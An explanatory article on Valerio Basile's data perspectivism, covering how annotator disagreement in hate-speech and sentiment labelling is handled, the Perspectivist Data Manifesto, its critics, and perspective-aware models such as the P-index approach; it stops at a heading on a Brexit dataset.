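# Valerio Basile's data perspectivism and disagreement among human annotators

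## Basile's career and how text is labelled for AI

Valerio Basile is a computer scientist at the University of Turin who works on natural language processing, the computer processing of human language. He is best known for arguing that when people label the same text differently, their disagreement often reflects legitimate viewpoints, so the makers of AI datasets should keep every label instead of reducing them to one "correct" answer. This position is called data perspectivism, and Basile set it out in the Perspectivist Data Manifesto.

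The claim concerns annotation, the labelling of texts by people. A program that sorts messages into hateful and harmless usually learns from examples that people have labelled, and researchers then test it on other examples labelled the same way. Any change to the labels therefore affects both the training and the test.

### From five opinions to one label

Suppose some researchers want a program that detects hate speech, and one of the tweets they have collected reads: "Another busload of them this morning. Hope the driver knows the way back." The researchers write guidelines that define hate speech and give examples of what does and doesn't count. Five annotators read the guidelines and label the tweet independently. Three label it hateful because they take "them" to mean migrants and read the second sentence as a wish to see them deported. The other two label it not hateful, one because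 he thinks "them" means football supporters, and the other because she sees a rude joke that doesn't meet the definition.

The researchers now have five labels for the tweet, but they usually publish only one. They label the tweet "hateful" by majority vote, and in the finished dataset it looks the same as a tweet on which all five people agreed. Reducing several labels to one is called aggregation. A dataset with one label per item, treated as the correct answer, is called a gold standard.

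Researchers often report how far their annotators agreed before the vote. Five annotators make ten pairs, and on this tweet four of the ten pairs agree, or 40%. Raw percentages can mislead, though. If only one tweet in ten is hateful, two people who label at random in that proportion will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The statistic called kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most agreement above chance that was possible:

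κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators who agree on 90% of such tweets therefore score (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa compares more. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly and also handles missing labels. Dataset builders have traditionally taken a low score as a sign of vague guidelines or careless annotators.

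Programs are then scored against the gold standard. Suppose 40 out of 100 tweets are hateful according to the gold standard, and a program flags 50 tweets, 30 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, is 30/50 or 0.60. Its recall, the share of hateful tweets that it flags, is 30/40 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.67, and it is low if either of them is low. Many competitions calculate F1 separately for the hateful tweets and the others, then average the two to get a macro-averaged F1, here 0.70. All these measures treat the gold label as correct, so a program that calls the busload tweet harmless is marked wrong, even though two people out of five gave the same answer.

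### Groningen: a judge and a game

Basile came to these questions from formal semantics, the study of meaning using logic. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he earned a master's degree in computer science at Bologna and then a doctorate at the University of Groningen in 2015, supervised by Johan Bos. His thesis was on generating sentences from logical formulas.

During his doctorate he worked on the Groningen Meaning Bank, a collection of English texts, each paired with a formal representation of its meaning that shows who did what to whom, when, and how one sentence relates to the next. Basile, Bos and colleagues described the method in *Developing a large semantically annotated corpus* (2012). Software produced a first analysis and people corrected it. Each correction went into a database as a "Bit of Wisdom", advice on one small decision, such as where a sentence ends or which sense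 of a word the writer meant. Linguists supplied some of the advice through an online editor, and players of a game were meant to supply the rest.

Two Bits of Wisdom could contradict each other, and Basile and colleagues wrote that a single one was an opinion and not necessarily correct. The corpus's database kept the conflicting opinions, but the published analysis of each text could follow only one of them. They therefore added a component called the judge, which settled conflicts by applying the experts' advice last. The first release contained 1,000 texts with 4,239 sentences.

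In the word-sense version of the game, Wordrobe, players saw a sentence or two with one word highlighted and chose among dictionary senses. There was no answer key, because the researchers hoped to create one from the players' answers. Players earned points when others gave the same answer, and they could stake between 10% and 100% of a question's points on being right. A drawback of rewarding agreement was that a player who noticed a defensible but unpopular reading would score better by not choosing it.

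In *Gamification for Word Sense Labeling* (2013), Venhuizen, Basile and colleagues assessed the quality of players' answers to 115 questions, each answered by six players. Four trained annotators labelled the same questions and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, which researchers generally count as substantial agreement. They were unanimous on 64% of the questions and discussed the rest until they agreed. The team used the agreed labels as the gold standard for testing several rules for turning players' answers into labels. Recall here means correct answers as a share of all 115 questions.

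| Rule for accepting the players' answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer, unless tied | 0.880 | 0.834 | 0.857 |
| At least 50% of players | 0.882 | 0.782 | 0.829 |
| At least 70% of players | 0.945 | 0.608 | 0.740 |
| All players | 0.975 | 0.347 | 0.512 |

A stricter rule gives cleaner labels but discards more questions. Even when all the players agreed, their answer could differ from the experts'. In one sentence, about the last Russian "troops" leaving in 1994, all six players chose the sense "soldiers collectively", with an average stake of 83%, while the experts had chosen "a group of soldiers". The disagreement was only about dictionary senses and involved nothing political or offensive. Venhuizen and colleagues conceded that one could argue for either answer, and suggested that a gold standard might give better results if it ranked the possible answers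 instead of selecting one.

### Shared tasks and Italian tweets

After Groningen, Basile spent two years at Inria, the French national institute for computing research, on a project in which machines learned about everyday objects from the Web. He then worked briefly at Sapienza University of Rome on a multilingual semantics project under Roberto Navigli. In April 2018 he moved to Turin to work on detecting hate speech in social media. He became an assistant professor there in 2019, and his staff page, *Valerio Basile*, now lists him as an associate professor.

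By the time Basile reached Turin, he had spent several years organising shared tasks. In a shared task, the organisers publish a labelled dataset, teams use it to build programs, and the organisers rank the programs on a second dataset whose labels they have held back. The organisers therefore have to produce a gold standard, a set of labels that dozens of strangers will treat as correct. In 2014 and 2016, Basile co-organised SENTIPOLC, the sentiment task at EVALITA, which is the evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Programs had to decide whether a tweet was subjective, whether it was positive, negative, both or neither, and whether it was ironic.

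In *Sentiment Polarity Classification at EVALITA*, Basile, Novielli and colleagues (2018) reviewed how they had made the labels. For the 2016 edition, two expert annotators marked the literal sentiment of 806 ironic tweets, ignoring the irony. They agreed on 53.8% of the tweets, and a third person decided the rest.

Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower labelled the new material. It included 1,500 tweets from TWITA, a long-running collection of Italian tweets that Basile described with Mirko Lai and Manuela Sanguinetti in 2018. The organisers paid 55 dollars for 9,517 judgements from 65 workers, with at least three for each tweet. CrowdFlower required test questions with known answers to screen out unreliable workers, but the organisers had difficulty writing them because so many tweets had no clear answer.

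The crowd workers also applied labels less often than the experts. Experts had marked about 68% of their tweets as subjective, while the crowd marked fewer than half. The crowd found overall negative sentiment in 11% of its tweets, whereas the experts' rates for the positive and negative labels ranged from 28% to 40%. Basile and colleagues attributed this to a more conservative reading of sentiment, perhaps because the guidelines had too few examples, and to "the intrinsic subjectivity of the task". The two groups had labelled different tweets, so differences between the texts may explain part of the gap. For 500 of the crowd's tweets in the test set, the organisers added two expert opinions, counted the crowd's answer as a third vote, and took the majority.

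The top three programs for polarity agreed better with the corrected labels than with the crowd's original ones. With the three programs and the gold standard treated as four annotators, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.453 to 0.524 for negative sentiment and from 0.518 to 0.564 for positive. For irony it stayed at about zero. Basile and colleagues noted that the same experts had labelled the training data, so the gains may have arisen simply because the corrected labels resembled what the programs had learned.

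In a second test, they split the 500 tweets at random into halves, scored every team's polarity results on each half, and correlated the two lists of scores. The correlation was 0.984 with the crowd's labels and 0.983 with the corrected ones. They concluded that the correction had basically no impact on the final evaluation. But the correlations show only that each set of labels was consistent with itself. A team's score could still have differed between the two sets, and a correlation between halves of the same set would not detect that.

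### HatEval

The largest of these exercises was HatEval, a task on hate speech at SemEval-2019, part of an international series of evaluations of language technology. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, defined hate speech as communication that disparages a person or group because of a characteristic such as race, gender or religion. They limited the task to hate speech against immigrants and women, in English and Spanish. Basile and his Turin colleagues Cristina Bosco, Viviana Patti and Manuela Sanguinetti organised it with Elisabetta Fersini, Debora Nozza, Francisco Rangel and Paolo Rosso.

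The dataset had 19,600 tweets, 13,000 in English and 6,600 in Spanish, of which 9,091 concerned immigrants and 10,509 women. The organisers found them by watching the accounts of likely victims, downloading the histories of known haters, and searching for keywords ranging from "refugee" to insults. About 10% of the tweets they annotated were hateful, so they raised the share to around 42% in the released data to give programs enough examples of both hateful and non-hateful tweets. They reserved 3,000 English and 1,600 Spanish tweets for testing.

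Subtask A was to decide whether a tweet was hateful. Subtask B also covered whether the hate was aimed at an individual or a group, and whether the author was aggressive. A tweet could be hateful without being aggressive. For example, a joke that the women on the subway ought to be making sandwiches counted as hateful, aimed at a group, and not aggressive.

Labelling followed the SENTIPOLC organisers' procedure. At least three untrained workers on Figure Eight (the new name of CrowdFlower) judged each tweet, and their most common answer became the crowd's label. Two experienced annotators, native or near-native speakers, then labelled every tweet. The final label was the majority vote among the crowd's label and the two experts' labels. Basile and colleagues wrote that this "does not erase the contribution of the crowd" and that they hoped it would bring the labels closer to the guidelines.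 However, two experts who agreed with each other could overrule the workers even when the workers were unanimous.

The organisers reported the platform's "confidence" score instead of kappa. This score combines agreement among workers with each worker's record of reliability. For hate speech it was 0.83 in English and 0.89 in Spanish. For the other two questions it was 0.70 and 0.73 in English, and 0.47 for both in Spanish. The organisers did not publish how often the two experts agreed with each other or with the crowd, which would have been more informative because the experts held the deciding votes.

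Seventy-four teams took part. The table compares the best result for each subtask with two baselines: a program that always gives the most frequent label, and a basic classifier that uses word frequencies. Subtask A is scored by macro-averaged F1, and subtask B by the share of tweets for which a program got all three labels right.

| | Best team | Most frequent label | Basic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
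| A, English | 0.651 | 0.367 | 0.451 |
| A, Spanish | 0.730 | 0.370 | 0.701 |
| B, English | 0.570 | 0.580 | 0.308 |
| B, Spanish | 0.705 | 0.605 | 0.588 |

These results are from 2019, and newer language models have since displaced the methods behind most of the leading entries, but the pattern of mistakes is still of interest. On the English test set, the top three programs all misclassified the same 569 of 2,971 tweets, and 89% of these were tweets they had flagged but that were labelled harmless in the gold standard. One was an affectionate tweet about a mother who shows off her new shoes and cheerfully calls herself a bitch. In Spanish, the top three programs shared 234 errors on 1,600 tweets, and 76% were false alarms.

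Some of those tweets may also have divided the annotators, but the published data do not show this because the organisers did not release the individual labels. Each line of the training file holds a number, the text of the tweet, and one 0 or 1 each for hate speech, target and aggressiveness. The dataset's public description, *Multilingual detection of hate speech against immigrants and women in Twitter*, lists the same three fields with one value each. The data therefore do not distinguish tweets on which the crowd and both experts agreed from tweets decided by two votes to one.

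### Tools and corpora for abusive language

HatEval was part of a broader effort in Turin on abusive language, nearly all of it joint work. The first publication from this effort listed in *Valerio Basile*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, is HurtLex, from 2018. Elisa Bassignana, Basile and Patti compiled it as a lexicon of hurtful words in several languages. A word list treats each entry the same wherever it occurs, so it misses context, as the example of the mother with the new shoes shows.

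In 2019, Arthur Capozzi, Lai, Basile and nine co-authors presented Contro l'odio ("against hatred"), a platform that put the detectors to public use by finding hate speech on social media and displaying the results. Marco Stranisci led the project, and the Italian Ministry of Labour and Social Policies funded it.

In 2020, Basile, Tommaso Caselli, Jelena Mitrović, Inga Kartoziya and Michael Granitzer produced AbuseEval, a dataset that separates explicit from implicit abuse and distinguishes abusive language from offensive language. Annotators have to infer implicit abuse, and those with different backgrounds will infer different things. Later that year, the same researchers except Kartoziya produced HateBERT, a version of Google's 2018 language model BERT retrained to detect abusive English.

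In 2021 Fabio Poletto led a systematic review of datasets for hate speech detection, with Basile, Sanguinetti, Bosco and Patti. In 2022 Simona Frenda, Alessandra Teresa Cignarella, Basile, Bosco, Patti and Rosso published a study of sarcasm used to convey hurtful language. Sarcasm combines irony and insult, which had given the SENTIPOLC and HatEval organisers the most trouble.

Meanwhile, Basile had begun to publish arguments against giving each text a single label, starting with the 2020 paper *It's the End of the Gold Standard as We Know It*. With Sohail Akhtar and Patti, he was also building hate speech models that took differences between annotators into account. In 2022 he helped found NLPerspectives, a workshop series on the subject.

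## The case against a single correct label

SENTIPOLC and HatEval both ended with one label per tweet. Basile (2020) argued in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* that this practice was mistaken for tasks like these. He called a task subjective when people's judgements depend on something about the judges, and objective when they depend only on the text, so careful annotators should all give the same label. He treated the two as ends of a scale. Part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, is near the objective end, and annotators who differ there have usually read the rules differently or made a mistake. Labelling offensive language is near the subjective end, and Basile wrote that in such cases "all the opinions of the annotators are correct".

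Basile argued that standard practice rests on an unstated assumption that each item has exactly one true label, on which human judgements converge. Practitioners use several annotators and a majority vote to reach that label. But if people legitimately differ, the vote only records which view was more common among those who happened to take part. Agreement scores such as kappa are also ambiguous, because a low score can mean either that the task is hard or that opinions diverge.

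Basile called on dataset builders to give equal consideration to labels that differ because opinions differ, and to always publish every individual label. He also called on researchers to test programs for highly subjective tasks against those individual labels. Otherwise, a program that has learned several viewpoints must still reduce them to one answer to match the majority's.

Basile demands equal consideration only for labels that come from diverging opinions, so anyone who follows this demand needs a way to tell opinions from mistakes. His paper offers no test for whether an individual label is one or the other. Publishing every label is the easiest of his demands to accept because it doesn't require such a test.

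### A simulation with ten annotators

Basile supported the argument with simulated data, which let him set the amounts of error and opinion. Ten simulated annotators, split into two equal groups, labelled 1,000 items as 0 or 1. Each item was a string of 100 binary features. He defined "difficulty" as the chance that an annotator would give a wrong label, and "subjectivity" as the chance that an item's label depended on the annotator's group. The features correlated with the labels, with 20% random noise, so a program's expected accuracy was about 80% when difficulty and subjectivity were both zero. Basile varied each from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1 and ran each of the 25 combinations ten times.

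Basile first scored a small neural network in the usual way, training and testing it on majority-vote labels. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but this link weakened as subjectivity increased. He then trained and tested a separate network on each annotator's labels and averaged the ten accuracies. The scores fell within much narrower ranges, and the effect of difficulty was much clearer. Basile took this as evidence that all the annotators' opinions matter, "not only in principle", but also for fairer evaluation.

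The inference is too strong, because a mean of ten scores varies less than a single score, whatever the scores measure. If the ten scores were independent, the standard deviation of their mean would be 1/√10, or about a third, of that of a single score. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about three quarters. Basile's ten scores weren't independent, since they came from the same items, but some of the narrowing must come from averaging alone.

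Voting also hides how difficult items are. Suppose ten annotators each err independently on 20% of items. On items where they all share an opinion, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The individual labels keep all the errors, so scores based on them should follow difficulty more closely even if nobody's opinions differed.

Part of the result does support Basile's position. His groups were equal in size, so an item on which they held opposite views would split the vote five to five if nobody made a mistake. With a 20% error rate, about a third of such items would still be tied, and the group that made fewer mistakes would win the rest. The majority label on these items is therefore close to random, a problem that scoring each annotator separately avoids. Checking whether the narrowing is greater at high subjectivity than at zero, where there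 are no differing opinions to preserve, would help show how much this contributes. Basile did not discuss that comparison.

The simulation supports the more modest claim that majority-vote scores don't distinguish hard tasks from divisive ones. Whether a minority's opinion deserves equal weight is a question of fairness, which the simulation can't settle.

### Annotator, item and context

The following year Basile, Fell and six colleagues (2021) extended the argument beyond subjective tasks in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*. They pointed out that annotators also disagree about parts of speech, word senses and which noun a pronoun refers to. They traced disagreement to three sources. The first is the annotators, whose values and experience differ in ways that age, gender and culture only partly explain. The second is the items, which can fit more than one label or be ambiguous,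 as jokes and political speeches often are on purpose. The third is context, since the same person may answer differently on another day or after a lapse of attention.

The busload tweet involves at least two of these sources of disagreement. The annotator who thought of football supporters disagreed with the majority because "them" is ambiguous. The one who saw a rude joke understood the tweet as the majority did but had a different threshold for hate speech. A lapse of attention, however, is not a viewpoint, so the three sources explain why labels differ without showing that every difference is worth keeping.

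Basile and colleagues also responded to researchers who wanted less disagreement in benchmarks. By their account, Samuel Bowman and George Dahl had proposed in 2021 to study biases and artefacts in the data to eliminate them, and Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman had suggested in 2009 testing programs only on items with high agreement. Basile and colleagues replied that this throws information away and "hides the true nature of the task". They also thought it unnecessary, since machine translation researchers had long scored programs against several acceptable translations.

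Leaving out the items that annotators disagree on makes a benchmark's ranking steadier. If two programs are one percentage point apart and the annotators split on a tenth of the items, the ranking may depend on who did the annotating. But without those items, the benchmark no longer measures how the programs handle contested texts, which are the ones a moderator most needs help with. Basile and colleagues conceded that there was no consensus yet on how to score programs on such items.

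### The manifesto

The Perspectivist Data Manifesto is a short web document that campaigns for perspectivism. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Basile co-wrote, lists the manifesto's three requests. The manifesto asks readers not to publish annotated datasets with aggregated labels alone. It also asks them to promote perspectivist methods to colleagues and in the footnotes of their papers, and to send in links to relevant literature and to datasets with disaggregated labels, meaning each annotator's own labels. Replies received over about six months in 2022 supplied some of the 40 publications that Frenda and colleagues considered.

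These requests are milder than some descriptions of them. Basile's abstract for the University of Bologna's *The Perspectivist approach to Natural Language Processing* cited the manifesto for the proposal "to never aggregate annotations". But Frenda and colleagues report a request that would allow a majority label as long as the individual labels came with it.

Accounts differ on who wrote the manifesto. Slides from a talk Basile gave in 2024 reportedly list him as sole author and give its date as 2020. However, Frenda and colleagues present the document as a statement of "our ideas", and Basile's 2021 preprint with Federico Cabitza describes it as a collaborative initiative with signatories. Cardiff NLP's *Mining and Modeling Perspectives in NLP* (2024) describes him as "among the main proponents", while the University of Bologna's *Modeling and Evaluation for Perspectivist NLP* describes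 him as "the main proponent". The safest reading is that Basile led the effort and others joined it.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021), the preprint that stated the position most fully, distinguished two versions. Weak perspectivists collect as many labels as they can for each item and then reduce them to one, by a vote or by a meeting at which every expert has a say. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels through training or testing. The simplest way is to include each item once per label, so the busload tweet would enter the training data five times, labeled hateful three times and not hateful twice.

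The boundary between weak and strong perspectivism is less clear than their names suggest. Basile and colleagues classify this copying technique as weak in their table of methods. Frenda and colleagues later defined weak perspectivism as collecting and analysing disaggregated labels, without mentioning the reduction to one. HatEval nearly qualifies as weak perspectivism under the original definition, since its organisers gathered at least five judgements per tweet before the vote. Only the strong version clearly departs from what dataset builders were already doing. In the abstract for *The perspectivist approach to natural language processing*, a 2022 talk for the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence, Basile described the strong version as extending the manifesto's principle to the full pipeline.

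The preprint also applied the argument to medicine. Pathologists grading slides of ovarian cancer had a kappa of only 0.25, and specialists looking for ischaemia, a restricted blood supply, in recordings of brain activity reached 0.29. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile used other examples in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, the version presented at the AAAI conference in 2023. In one study, experts identifying Parkinson's disease disagreed in over half the cases, and some disagreement remained after group discussion. In another, 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and no expert agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images.

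These figures are a good reason to distrust a gold standard based on the opinions of one or three doctors, but a weaker reason to treat every opinion as correct. Whether a patient has a certain kind of tumour doesn't depend on what pathologists think. Basile and colleagues mention cases in which most raters are wrong and the real experts are a minority, and they suggest giving more weight to the most reliable raters on tasks with low agreement. That is sensible in a hospital, but it differs from the equal consideration that Basile had demanded for offensive language.

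Basile and colleagues conceded three drawbacks to their approach. Hiring several raters is slow and expensive, standard learning methods are designed for one label per item, and it is harder to tell how good a model is without a single right answer. They recommend at least 12 raters per item to get a statistically significant majority on a yes-or-no question. HatEval's 19,600 tweets would have needed at least 235,200 judgements by that standard, compared with a minimum of 98,000 under the procedure its organisers used.

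### CrowdTruth and human label variation

Before Basile, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty questioned the single label in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They listed seven "myths" of annotation, and Cabitza and colleagues built on their criticism of two: that every example has one correct interpretation, and that disagreement is bad. Aroyo and Welty proposed instead to measure how a crowd's answers spread over the reasonable interpretations of a sentence. They had already published on an approach called CrowdTruth, and a later version of it scores the quality of the items, workers and annotations together.

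In 2020, Basile cited Aroyo and Welty's CrowdTruth as a framework for using the information in disagreement. CrowdTruth measures how much a crowd disagrees, but it does not model where the disagreement comes from. Basile's main addition was a concern with who held each opinion. He wanted to preserve the outlooks of particular people and groups, and to test programs against them. Frenda and colleagues made the same distinction in their survey, which excludes work that uses disagreement chiefly to build better classifiers and gives Aroyo and Welty's paper as an example of such work.

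In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank, a co-author of the 2021 position paper, preferred the broader term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, excluding errors such as attention slips. She avoided "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold, whereas a picture can show both a bird and a tree. Human label variation covers several lines of work, including perspectivism and research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one study of natural language inference, at least 20% of the data showed plausible variation.

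Plank supported the call to release individual labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset. But a definition that excludes errors doesn't help anyone find them, and she listed separating errors from signal as an open problem.

### Telling opinions from errors

An annotator who clicks at random produces labels that look like dissent. If researchers keep every label, their models will learn from random clicks as well as real opinions. One solution is to look for patterns across many items, which Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) do with a statistical model called NUTMEG. It builds on MACE, an earlier model that estimates each annotator's reliability but assumes that each item has one true label for everybody. NUTMEG instead assumes that each item has one true label for each group of annotators.

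The model treats every label as the result of two steps. An annotator is attentive with probability θ, and then gives her group's true answer. Otherwise she answers according to a habit of her own, which might be to pick at random or always to choose "not hateful". The probability that she gives label *a* is therefore

P(*a*) = θ × [1 if *a* is her group's answer, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ξ(*a*)

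where ξ(*a*) is how often she chooses *a* when inattentive. With two labels, an annotator who is attentive 90% of the time and otherwise guesses will give her group's answer 95% of the time. The program sees only the labels and the groups, and estimates the true answers, θ and ξ together. If several otherwise reliable members of a group give the same unusual label, it will tend to count that as the group's view. If one annotator often departs from her own group, her θ falls and her labels count for less.

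Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed more often, the older methods got more of the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG still recovered most of those answers. Its estimates of the annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. With five labels per item, NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy on the minority's answers when the minority made up 30% of the annotators, but even 15 labels were too few when it made up 10%.

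The simulated annotators behaved just as the model assumes, so this test favored it. On real ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted different groups' politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on majority-vote, MACE or unfiltered labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues attributed this to a lack of systematic differences between the groups, and found when they read the data that most of the examples were highly subjective.

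The method's main weakness is that it protects only minorities that researchers have already identified. Within a group, NUTMEG treats any departure from the common answer as "spam". If all five annotators of the busload tweet belonged to one group, it would probably dismiss the two who said "not hateful", much as a majority vote does.

### Which groups, and which limits

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) question whether perspectivists in general sort annotators into the right groups. They are sympathetic to perspectivism and argue, for instance, that an annotator far from the average may know more than the others about the community a text concerns, in which case the average judgment is the prejudiced one. But they object to the assumption that demographics account for most disagreement. In one study of hate speech, gender, age, education and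 sexual orientation, each taken alone, did not predict disagreement effectively. In another, race mattered but gender and education did not, while people's use of social media and their views on whether toxic content is a problem were very useful predictors.

This is consistent with Basile's 2021 position paper, which had already called demographic explanations partial. It also means that a dataset with an even mix of ages and genders may still miss the differences that matter. Fleisig and colleagues recommend asking annotators about whatever is likely to divide them on the task. To catch careless work without penalizing dissent, they suggest checking whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item again, or including a few items so clear that nobody could reasonably disagree.

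Fleisig and colleagues also want researchers to say which disagreements they will accept. An annotator may label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limits are far harder to set for hate speech, and perspectivists often leave them unstated. Basile's demand for equal consideration would seem to cover even the opinion that no insult to migrants can be hateful. Fleisig and colleagues don't say where the limit should be, only that researchers should set it openly and not leave it to whoever signs up to annotate.

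Sometimes an organisation has already decided which label is correct. A social media company, for example, needs a program that applies its content policy, whatever its annotators think of that policy. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, therefore distinguish descriptive annotation, which encourages annotators to use their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets.

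| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked whether it met the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Asked whether it met the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines produced high agreement, while a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal feelings. This complicates Basile's definition of a subjective task, because it means that subjectivity depends on the question and the instructions as well as on the phenomenon. High agreement also does not prove that a label is correct. The annotators with detailed guidelines agreed because they were applying the same rules, and different rules could have led them to agree on different labels.

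Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, and mainly criticise datasets whose builders never chose between them. Frenda and colleagues accept the distinction and class perspectivist annotation as descriptive. Individual labels are worth keeping under a fixed policy too, because a dissenting label can reveal a gap in the guidelines even though it doesn't deserve equal weight. Röttger and colleagues warn that the process of writing the policy can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it, though critics can at least challenge written rules.

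### Truth and labour

Mathieu Valette, a linguist in Paris, makes a more basic objection in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (2024), arguing that perspectivists confuse truth with sincerity. An annotator who calls a tweet hateful may be honestly reporting her reaction, but that reaction is a fact about her, not the tweet. Valette adds that if her reaction is what counts, researchers should ask whether she was tired, hungry or worried at the time.

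Basile has a fair answer to Valette's objection in the case of offensive language. Offence depends partly on how people react, so an honest report of a reaction is the right kind of evidence. The answer doesn't work for ovarian cancer, where a sincere pathologist can be wrong. The objection is therefore strongest against extending perspectivism to supposedly objective tasks.

Valette also objects to annotators' working conditions. Annotation is repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and it can expose people to a stream of abuse. He compares it to a production line and observes that the manifesto says aggregation and harmonisation "destroy any personal opinion" but mentions pay only in a footnote. He suspects that arduous conditions cause some of the variation perspectivists value. He would rather have skilled people study whole texts and their origins, or use material that comes with its own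 labels, such as reviews with ratings.

Ratings of that kind are cheap and spare the annotators, but they record what the writer thought. A hate speech detector also has to account for how a message strikes its readers, so someone has to ask them. Cabitza and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they rewarded their raters and how long the labelling took. But reporting bad conditions doesn't improve them, and a method that calls for 12 raters where three used to be enough will require much more of the work that Valette describes.

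## Training models on several viewpoints

Training a model on one copy of each item for every label it received blends the annotators' views. The model may learn to give the busload tweet about a 60% chance of being hateful, but it can't predict how a particular annotator or group would label it. Basile and his colleagues in Turin wanted perspective-aware models that could do this, and they began by looking for groups of annotators with similar opinions.

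### The polarization index

Akhtar, Basile and Patti explained the polarization index, or P-index, in *Whose Opinions Matter?* (2021). The index measures how far an item divides two groups of annotators. It is high when the members of each group agree with one another but the two groups disagree.

The calculation starts with the agreement in a set of labels. For a yes-or-no question, the chi-squared statistic (χ²) measures how far the answers depart from an even split. Dividing it by the number of labels, *n*, gives an agreement score:

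a = χ² / n = ((yes labels − no labels) / n)²

The score is 1 if everyone gives the same label and 0 if the labels split evenly. The P-index is the average of the two groups' scores, multiplied by one minus the score for all the annotators together:

P = (a₁ + a₂) / 2 × (1 − a_all)

Suppose one group labels a tweet {1, 0, 0} and the other labels it {1, 1, 1}. The first group's agreement is (1/3)², or 0.11, and the second's is 1. Together they gave four 1s and two 0s, so the overall agreement is (2/6)², also 0.11. P is therefore (0.11 + 1) / 2 × (1 − 0.11), or about 0.49. If the groups had answered {0, 0, 0} and {1, 1, 1}, each would agree perfectly, the overall agreement would be 0, and P would be 1. (The preprint prints the formula for *a* with a stray "1 −" in front, which its own worked examples contradict.)

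Random labeling errors can also raise the index. If one group's labels are {1, 1, 0} and the other's are {1, 1, 1}, P is 0.31, even if the single 0 was a mistake. Six people who label by tossing coins will average about 0.24 when divided into two groups of three. An average P-index therefore means little until researchers compare it with the averages for other ways of dividing the same annotators.

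In 2019, Akhtar and his colleagues first used the index to clean training data. They made more copies of the less polarized tweets and deleted the most polarized ones, and their classifiers generally improved. This was nearly the opposite of keeping every opinion, because the deleted tweets were the ones on which two groups held clear and conflicting views.

### One model per group

Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) used the P-index to preserve annotators' differing views in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*. They tried every way of dividing a dataset's annotators into two groups and chose the division with the highest average P-index. They then took a majority vote within each group, which produced two gold standards for the same tweets, and trained a BERT model on each. An "inclusive" classifier flagged a tweet as hate speech if either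 model did.

The researchers tested this on three datasets. Two used the same 6,361 English tweets, one with labels for sexism and the other for racism; 810 tweets were sexist and 100 racist. The third had 1,859 Italian tweets on LGBT topics, labelled by five volunteers for the Italian organisation Arcigay, and 224 were homophobic. The researchers trained on 80% of the tweets, tested on the rest, and averaged five runs. The ordinary model in the table learned from the majority vote of all the annotators.

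| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, ordinary model | 0.812 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Sexism, either-model rule | 0.665 | 0.939 | 0.778 |
| Racism, ordinary model | 0.852 | 0.194 | 0.312 |
| Racism, either-model rule | 0.532 | 0.612 | 0.542 |
| Homophobia, ordinary model | 0.415 | 0.231 | 0.273 |
| Homophobia, either-model rule | 0.302 | 0.502 | 0.367 |

F1 rose on all three datasets, but the rule itself explains part of the increase. The combined classifier finds every hateful tweet that either model finds, so its recall can't be lower than either model's. It also repeats both models' false alarms, which tends to lower precision. The sexism test set had roughly 160 sexist tweets, so the averages in the table correspond to finding about 37 more of them and raising about 50 more false alarms. One group's model did better on its own, with an F1 of 0.802.

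An ordinary model can make the same trade if its threshold for flagging a tweet is lowered from the usual 50% estimated probability of hate to, for example, 30%. This also raises recall and usually lowers precision. The ordinary racism model had the most to gain, since 85% of the tweets it flagged were racist but it missed four racist tweets out of five. Lowering its threshold until it flagged as many tweets as the combined classifier would have tested whether the gain came from the annotators' viewpoints or just from flagging more, but Akhtar and colleagues did not report such a test. The racism result is also fragile because recall was measured on only 20 racist tweets, a fifth of the 100 in the dataset, so the rise in recall means finding about 12 of them instead of four.

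There is also little sign that the search found two camps in the racism data. Kappa was 0.23 among all the annotators and 0.22 and 0.25 within the two groups, so agreement within each group was about the same as agreement overall.

### The Brexit dataset

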